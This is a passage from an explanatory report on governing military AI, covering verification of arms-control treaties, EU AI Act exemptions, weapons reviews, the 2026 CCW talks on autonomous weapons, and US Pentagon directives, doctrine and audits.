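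Even then, if A is sure that B will race anyway, A does better by racing from the start than by waiting for inspectors to catch B. For a treaty to work, each state must therefore also believe that the other intends to comply. Repeated dealings can help build that belief, but only if each state can find out what the other did last time.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues for treaties on similar grounds. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, stress that war is not zero-sum, so enemies can both gain from an agreement. They cite Cold War treaties that limited missile defences and removed whole classes of nuclear weapons. They also report the opposing views that arms control can expose weaknesses, can make war more likely by disturbing the balance of power, and cannot change states' conflicting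 interests.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If an unreliable weapon often hit its owner's troops, racing against a restrained rival might be worth 2 instead of 5. Each state would then prefer restraint as long as the other did too, even without inspectors. Some rules also put an army at little or no disadvantage in battle. A requirement to check that software can tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones may well help the army that follows it, whatever its rivals do.

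Defenders of the exemption can reply that even useful checks take time. If the enemy changes its jamming every month, a three-month review could leave soldiers with software that no longer works. That is a reason for fast reviews, with exceptions for urgent updates. The argument about rivals is a weak reason to exempt an army from testing its own systems, and is strongest against giving up an effective weapon when rivals keep theirs.

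### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

According to Fujimoto and Benz, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Because their warheads differed, inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Trained experts from either side could check the reading against an objective standard.

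No such measurement exists for what an AI system will do. An inspector could examine a drone and its software, but the army could install different software that evening. Copying software takes seconds and leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. The same chips can run a weather forecast or a targeting program.

Access to the model would not settle the matter either. Fujimoto and Benz note that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Tests show only how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of. In the game, the measures that raise *p*, such as access to the model, its training data and its logs, also raise *k*. An inspector who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may gain much of its military capability, whereas inspecting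 a missile does not give the inspector a working missile.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that it "has been notoriously violated". Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of verification on three conditions: both governments and private companies do the research, the ability to do that research has spread around the world, and most of the research is dual-use. All three apply to AI, which also changes faster.

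Some verification of AI may still be possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects well-resourced states to be the main threat but argues that imperfect measures can be useful in combination. In the game, a check that detects 30 per cent of cheating falls short of the required one half. Two such checks, if independent, would together miss 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, and so catch 51 per cent. In practice the checks may not be independent, since a state with a hidden data centre could evade both.

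Computing power is one thing inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring it in military AI because they hypothesize that it is more closely linked to risk there than in AI generally. They acknowledge that this needs research. Monitoring may work better for large models that help plan a campaign than for small programs that guide a drone to its target.

Arms limits depend on political will as much as on technology. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so even weapons that inspectors know how to count can end up without limits. For now, the argument about rivals is stronger against a treaty that bans a software capability than against one that limits warheads, because neither state could be confident of catching the other breaking it. That problem has little bearing on domestic rules, since a government does not need a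 rival's permission to inspect its own army's software.

### What the critics propose

Civil society groups argue that the AI Act's exclusions are too broad, but their proposals are fairly moderate. An ECNL paper proposed exempting AI used only for operations with military or defence implications, carried out by military capabilities under the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. It wanted governments to justify each national security exemption as strictly necessary and proportionate. European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other groups endorsed the paper. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group that also signed it, said the Act's safeguards should apply to systems that people could use for military or national security purposes.

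The critics' main fear is surveillance. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of the campaign Stop Killer Robots warned that governments could "recycle" banned systems by claiming a national security purpose. They called for risk and impact assessments before such systems are deployed and throughout their use. ECNL cites Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It was nominally for national security, but police forces allegedly used it too, and its abuse led to human rights violations around the world.

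Pegasus is good evidence that a stated purpose does not limit what buyers do, but it is weaker evidence about software that an army uses only in combat. ECNL's wording is also flawed because national armies often act outside the EU's common policy. A member state's own combat operation might therefore have fallen under the Act, although this is where the treaty argument is strongest. A better amendment would exempt military operations whichever government or organisation runs them, but keep civilian duties for hospitals, recruitment and domestic surveillance of civilians.

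### Civilian rules that reach armies anyway

Civilian regulation may affect defence ministries even where the law exempts them. In a study sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, Cheverton calls the boundaries of the exclusions "porous" because AI has both civilian and military uses. She mainly worries that civilian rules will make military AI scarcer, costlier or riskier to build, which is the opposite of the campaigners' worry.

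She describes several ways this could happen. Rules for general-purpose models could change the products that armies can buy. Privacy and copyright law could limit the data available for training. Restrictions on police AI could shrink the market for surveillance tools, leaving armies to pay more for each copy. Competition law could force a supplier to break up, and different data rules could make it harder for allies to develop systems together.

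Cheverton recommends that armies align their technical standards with civilian ones where possible and adopt civilian tools for assessing risk and safety. This would reduce costs and help different countries' systems work together. It could also help military and civilian aircraft share airspace safely.

A company that sells AI to both intelligence agencies and civilian authorities has a reason to follow the AI Act for both. Verfassungsblog points out that it might otherwise need two versions of its product, one that complies and one that does not. A separate version just to avoid the Act may not be worth the expense. EU data protection law can also apply when an intelligence agency's AI uses personal data that a private company collected.

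How much protection this gives depends on the supplier. An army that buys a commercial language model may get documentation and safety tests that civilian law required, but it can still use the model in ways those tests didn't cover. A contractor that builds drone software only for armies has no civilian customers, and its products are often the ones most directly involved in the use of lethal force.

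## What international rules cover military AI?

A company that makes drone software only for armies has no duties under the EU's AI Act, but international law still binds the states that buy the software. No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The binding rules are general ones about weapons and attacks, and some states have added voluntary commitments on AI. Talks on a dedicated treaty cover only autonomous weapons. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years drafting a text, but they did not decide whether it will be binding.

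### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to conduct a weapons review, a legal check of whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a weapon, so a country that imports a drone must review it even if the exporter has already done so.

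The reviewers are usually military lawyers, with help from engineers and doctors. They mainly ask:

- Does a treaty ban or restrict this kind of weapon?
- Can soldiers aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects?
- Does it cause injuries worse than its military purpose requires?
- Would it do widespread, lasting and severe damage to the environment?

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner. Reviewers can also attach conditions, such as allowing a drone to search for armoured vehicles only away from towns and for no more than 20 minutes.

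More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on states that are not parties, including India, Israel and the United States. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Article 36 does not set a procedure for weapons reviews, require states to publish their findings or give any outside body the power to check them. Each state therefore checks its own compliance, and a careless review may never be discovered. Only a minority of parties are known to have a standing review procedure.

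Software also changes after the review. Lawyers generally accept that a significant modification needs a new review, but Article 36 does not specify how large the change must be. An engineer can usually predict how a new barrel will affect a gun, but the effects of a software update are harder to predict. For example, an update that helps a drone recognise tanks in fog may also make it mistake more tractors for tanks, and engineers would find this out only by testing it on tractors.

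Testing every software update properly takes a lot of work. Suppose reviewers want 95 per cent confidence that the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 sightings. They would need about 3,000 independent sightings without an error, because software with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing that test (0.999 to the power 3,000). If the army updates the software every month and repeats the full test each time, it needs about 36,000 sightings a year.

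Quick wartime tests can fall far short of that standard. In Ukraine's trial of AI-guided drones, a drone needed only two hits in three attempts to pass. Even three hits in three attempts would not rule out a 60 per cent failure rate at the same level of confidence. The trial measured performance rather than legality, but a reviewer who had only its results would know very little about the drone.

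Some test evidence from one version of the software still applies to the next, and simulations cost less than flights. An army could approve the software together with a fixed set of tests, and send an update back to the lawyers only if it fails a test or adds a new kind of target. But the enemy keeps changing what the drone sees, so the tests also go out of date.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

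The main forum for new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. They still banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them, and that protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. But those lasers were easy to define and armies lost little by giving them up, whereas neither is true of autonomous weapons.

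Diplomats first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Two years later they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties and works by consensus. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of a future text that might or might not be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from that draft, and a year later more than 70 said so.

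The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises them. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon combined with technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. The description excludes a system if the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

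Under the elements, states should:

- keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of the operation
- make sure that people can stop or disable the weapon where feasible
- guard against biased data and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The elements also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

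In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which assists victims of war and promotes the law of war, urged states to keep the prohibitions then in the draft. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later noted that the experts had failed to agree on specific prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was not included in the final text.

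### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November, and had to decide what to do with the elements. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to move towards "a legally binding instrument" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol by a deadline. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of discussing them again first. The ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year. It called for banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest.

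In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text, saying that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names these two and the United States as the main obstacles to a stronger mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that campaigners put most of the blame on Russia. The final document does not record who objected or why, so it is hard to say how much each country's opposition mattered.

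Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In a 2022 paper, China supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so the ban would restrict China very little.

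The table compares the main proposals with the decision.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
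| Decision | A text of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

Under the decision, the expert group must "elaborate" an instrument that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether that law needs further development. In its report, it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

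The group's new mandate goes further than the one from 2023 because the group must now write the instrument itself, not just its elements. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the others gave it up, as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color therefore overstated the result when it reported that states had agreed to open formal negotiations.

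The group has 20 meeting days over two years, and the seven states wanted more than that for 2027 alone. It must also adopt its report by consensus, so any government that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block a recommendation for them in 2028.

The conference also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not carry out its ordinary review of how states apply the existing protocols. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this "very unfortunate", according to Africanews, but welcomed the new mandate. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that delegates had shut observers out of many discussions. Their exclusion makes it harder for outsiders to learn which governments blocked what.

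### The General Assembly vote and ways around consensus

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The committee deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining.

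Support had grown slightly since 2025, when 156 states backed a similar text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The request was also stronger than the one in resolution 80/57, in which the UN General Assembly had asked the parties only to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

The full Assembly must confirm a committee vote, usually in December, and even then the resolution is only a recommendation. It cannot amend the CCW or oblige the treaty's parties to negotiate. Four of the five states that voted no are parties to the CCW (North Korea is not), so any of those four could still stop the same proposal in Geneva despite losing by 158 votes in New York.

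Supporters of a treaty can also turn to the General Assembly, which can call a negotiating conference by majority vote. It did so in December 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Governments adopted that treaty seven months later, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Article 8 of the CCW offers another possibility. If a majority of the parties agree to a request for a new protocol, the UN must convene a conference to consider it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements, only one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the 128. Some of the 66 might refuse to force a conference on the United States or Russia, and the conference would probably still try to adopt the protocol by consensus.

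### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also made voluntary commitments that cover military AI more broadly. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states endorsed a short call to action. A more detailed "blueprint for action" followed in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, governments considered a list of principles on matters such as human responsibility, chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training.

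The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it pledge to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their lives and be able to switch them off. Its definition of military AI covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

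| Commitment | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel; Russia was not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024, including the United States | China, Russia, India |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine | The United States, China, Russia |

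Support at the REAIM summits fell as the texts became more specific. Only 41 per cent of the governments in A Coruña signed the document, even though it was not legally binding. The United States declined probably more because of its change of government than because of the wording, but that change cannot explain why so many others also declined.

The General Assembly has passed separate resolutions on military AI. In the first, adopted in December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. A second resolution, a year later, provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. These resolutions brought in many governments that had never attended a REAIM summit, but they do not limit what an army may build or use.

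### Treaty or voluntary norms?

The United States argues for a voluntary text partly on grounds of speed, but the timetable it proposed does not fit that argument well. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took effect less than three years after it was adopted. If states had adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2027, as the seven states' schedule would have allowed, and accepted it at the same pace, it would have taken effect in 2030. The United States wanted the first version of its voluntary text by the end of 2029.

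A better argument is that treaties are hard to update. A treaty that specified test methods for image-recognition software could be out of date before it took effect, and the parties would need consensus to amend it. But a ban on weapons that target people does not depend on any particular software. States could put the prohibitions in a protocol and the technical standards in a separate document that they can revise every year.

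Whether existing law already covers the problem depends on the proposed prohibition. International law already prohibits weapons that soldiers cannot aim at a particular military target, so a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would mostly restate an existing principle as a clearer common rule. Each state now decides privately how much unpredictability to accept. A protocol could set the same limit for every state, although each government would still apply it to its own weapons.

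A ban on targeting people, by contrast, would be new law, because soldiers may now attack enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon. The argument for treating machines differently is partly moral and partly practical. A tank remains a military target as long as it can fight, but a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is protected from attack, and a drone may not be able to distinguish a soldier raising his hands from one raising a rifle. Opponents of a ban can fairly answer that artillery cannot recognise surrender either, and that a machine that selects targets carefully might kill fewer civilians than shells do. That answer is stronger for a weapon tested in realistic conditions than for a cheap drone with new recognition software.

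The ICRC's proposal would still permit much military autonomy. Autonomous weapons could target only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars, and not civilian objects that become targets through their use, such as a school with soldiers inside. Ukraine's AI-guided interceptors could keep shooting down Shahed drones. But if the interceptor maker SkyFall turned its person-recognition software into a weapon that chose its own human targets, the proposal would ban that weapon.

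The most serious objection to a treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons would stay out. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. In 2024 the Japanese government said it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones, and it wanted the technologically advanced states to take part.

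The landmine ban offers evidence for both sides. After the CCW produced only weak limits on anti-personnel mines, a group of governments negotiated a complete ban outside it in 1997, and about 160 states now belong to the treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still shrank the legal trade in mines and led members to destroy tens of millions of them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they wanted mines for their own defence. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason, especially since verifying it would be harder than counting mines.

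Voluntary norms have not brought in all the major powers. Russia has joined none of the commitments in the table, China endorsed only the vaguest, and the United States declined the most recent. A voluntary text is still useful for things governments are willing to do anyway, such as sharing test methods or training their lawyers. But the evidence from REAIM gives little reason to expect voluntary commitments to succeed where a treaty cannot in limiting weapons that at least one major power does not want to give up.

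### What the autonomous weapons talks leave out

The CCW talks cover a small part of military AI. Like the Pentagon's definition, the experts' description of an autonomous weapon includes drones that search an area for their own targets. It excludes Ukraine's target-lock drones as long as the pilot also decides when to attack. It also excludes logistics and intelligence software. Separate discussions cover cyber operations and the use of AI with nuclear weapons.

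The most important omission is decision-support systems. If software recommends a target and an officer approves it, the weapon used to strike it is not autonomous under the experts' description, whether the officer studied the recommendation for an hour or approved it after fifteen seconds. A protocol based on this description could therefore encourage a worse arrangement, in which an army avoids the rules by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon but gives the operator too little time to use it properly.

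The same gap exists for automation bias. Under the elements, states should guard against it in autonomous weapons, but it is at least as dangerous when an officer reviews a long list of recommended targets. AI has reportedly been used in Gaza and Iran mostly to propose targets, so the elements would not apply to most of its use there.

An officer who approves a strike must still obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions when software ranks the targets. It is less clear whether a state must review that software beforehand. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as new weapons. The software arguably changes how an army chooses whom to attack, which would make it a method of warfare. A state could reply that the software only processes information, like a map or a spreadsheet. Treating it as a method of warfare fits the purpose of Article 36 better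 when officers routinely act on the rankings, but no court has settled the question.

The General Assembly's 2024 resolution partly filled this gap by asking for governments' views, with a focus on uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. This put decision-support systems on the UN's agenda. The Political Declaration also covers them, but neither text is binding, so targeting software is subject to fewer specific international rules than lasers designed to blind people.

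## What rules do armed forces set for themselves?

International law has few rules specific to AI, so most detailed rules are in armed forces' own directives and doctrine. These can be more precise than a treaty, but the institution that must follow them usually also writes them, grants the exceptions and investigates breaches. The United States has the most public record of any major military power. As of early December 2026, its main public policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2023, and an update is three months overdue.

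### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version keeps the central rule that people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

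The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, pointed out that neither version explains what level of human judgment is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called the word "appropriate" flexible and argued that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. Suppose a commander confirms that a stretch of desert is free of civilians, then sends a drone to destroy any enemy tank it finds there in the next 20 minutes. Nobody approves the individual attacks, but this could satisfy the directive because the commander has decided where, when and against what to use force.

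Directive 3000.09 therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. A Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That seems inconsistent with the directive's definition of autonomous weapons and its procedure for approving them.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted it to adapt to new technology. There is a good case for some flexibility, since a gun with seconds to stop a rocket cannot wait for the kind of approval that a strike near a town should have. But an undefined standard is hard to breach, because someone can call almost any level of involvement appropriate.

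### Testing without a pass mark

The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. After the first round of operational tests, developers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

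The U.S. Department of Defense directive sets no numerical limit on failures. It defines minimising them as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". One programme could therefore accept one wrong attack in 10,000 and another could accept one in 100. A single limit for every weapon would make little sense, but the directive could have required each programme to set its own before testing began.

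The directive relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to set testing standards and judge whether the most important programmes have met them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff by about half.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the decision on development, and the under secretary for acquisition for the decision on fielding. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon allows for human judgment, that the tests were realistic, that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have completed a weapons review. A substantial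 change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings requires new approvals.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a target an operator has selected
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects
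- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The exemption for weapons that defend bases is sensible because they have little time to act and mostly shoot at rockets and drones.

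The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to stretch. It covers some missiles that lock on to a target after launch, if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the missile's view. If another vehicle drives into view, the missile may attack that one. Whether such a missile counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on its crew's instructions, so changing them could change whether the missile needs senior approval.

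The directive also excludes cyber tools and any system that is not a weapon. Stand-alone software that recommends targets is probably excluded because it is not a weapon, which leaves the same gap as in the Geneva talks.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, and the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish waivers or approvals. Human Rights Watch (2023) found no confirmation that any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 version. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. Few weapons may have needed a review, or the Pentagon may have not disclosed the reviews. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot judge how demanding the process is.

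### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. Its main aim is to speed up the deployment of AI. It requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced commercial models widely available to their staff without delay.

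The memorandum also sets safety standards that require AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition, and perhaps so could one whose software an officer corrects only after a bad strike.

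NSPM-11 does not use the phrase "human judgment", and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Its accountability section holds commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and violations of Americans' privacy, but does not mention harm to civilians in an attack.

NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Other military rules may still require such testing and oversight.

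Other provisions require agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement bears on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### The overdue update

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It did not specify whether the update should tighten or loosen the rules. The new version must follow the memorandum's general policy, which calls for both faster adoption and systems that people can control.

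As of early December, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline for revising it, or it may have finished a revision that it has not released. Nobody can sue to enforce the deadline, because the memorandum creates no rights that a court could enforce. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public will not see all of the rules.

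The possible changes worry some members of Congress. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. Horowitz was less concerned because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably.

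The Pentagon has sped up some reviews without changing the directive. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order on counter-drone weapons. Under the order, lawyers should finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and one service may not repeat another's safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Many of these weapons are exempt from senior review because they defend bases against objects, so the legal review and ordinary testing are the main checks. Ten days is probably enough to review a jammer much like one already in service, but it could be too short for new recognition software unless the lawyers receive thorough test results at the start.

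### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, and the latest public version dates from 2018. The new version is known through a report by Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document. The Indian broadcaster NDTV carried the report.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates each action (a human "in the loop") to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human "on the loop"). The chapter adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt fully autonomous systems.

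The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. It holds commanders responsible for attacks whatever tools they use, and it adds material on reducing civilian harm. The revision came shortly after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. It is unclear whether the document reflects lessons from that war.

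When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the statement is not a rule, and it doesn't define "critical operational decisions". It could be true even if officers approved the software's recommendations within seconds.

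The statement is also hard to reconcile with some older weapons. The Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to find and fire at incoming missiles by itself for decades. The official may have meant only newer software. If so, the assurance does not cover every American weapon that can select its own targets.

Doctrine has less force than a legal ban. American commanders are expected to follow it but may depart from it when exceptional circumstances require. The April text is better evidence of what the Pentagon expects to do in future than of what it now allows.

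### What Congress may add

A defense secretary can replace a directive without a vote. The Senate's version of the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would put some of the Pentagon's policies into law, which only Congress could repeal. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also make some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons legally binding, and require the Pentagon to report incidents with such weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

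The bill's human-judgment clause repeats the directive's phrase, which neither document defines, so the reporting duties may matter more. At present, a committee may not know that a weapon has failed, but if it received test results and incident reports, it could ask why.

The bill's future is uncertain. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives its status on 17 November. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July the full Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to begin debate, and it had not returned to the bill since. The House had passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, and staff from both chambers' armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both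 chambers, will have to start again. Congress has passed such a bill every year since 1961, but negotiators could still drop the AI provisions to reach an agreement.

The same negotiations affect a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorize such a command. The Senate bill would authorize a similar one, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that this provision may not survive the negotiations. If Congress does not act, parts of the project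 could still go ahead, because the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo that Vincent obtained.

Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new Autonomous Warfare Command as it does to other commands. However, the directive lists the officials responsible for designing and testing weapons, including the head of Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. The new command is supposed to have similar powers, so an updated directive should add its commander to the list.

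### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has examined how well the Pentagon follows its broader promises on AI. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in 2020, added six "tenets" in 2021 for carrying them out, and issued a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

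The auditors asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each. One project would equip the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle with sensors that detect and track enemy drones, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Another is a network of AI agents that helps small Marine Corps units make decisions when they lose contact with their commanders. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, includes some of the officials' answers.

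| What officials told the GAO | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
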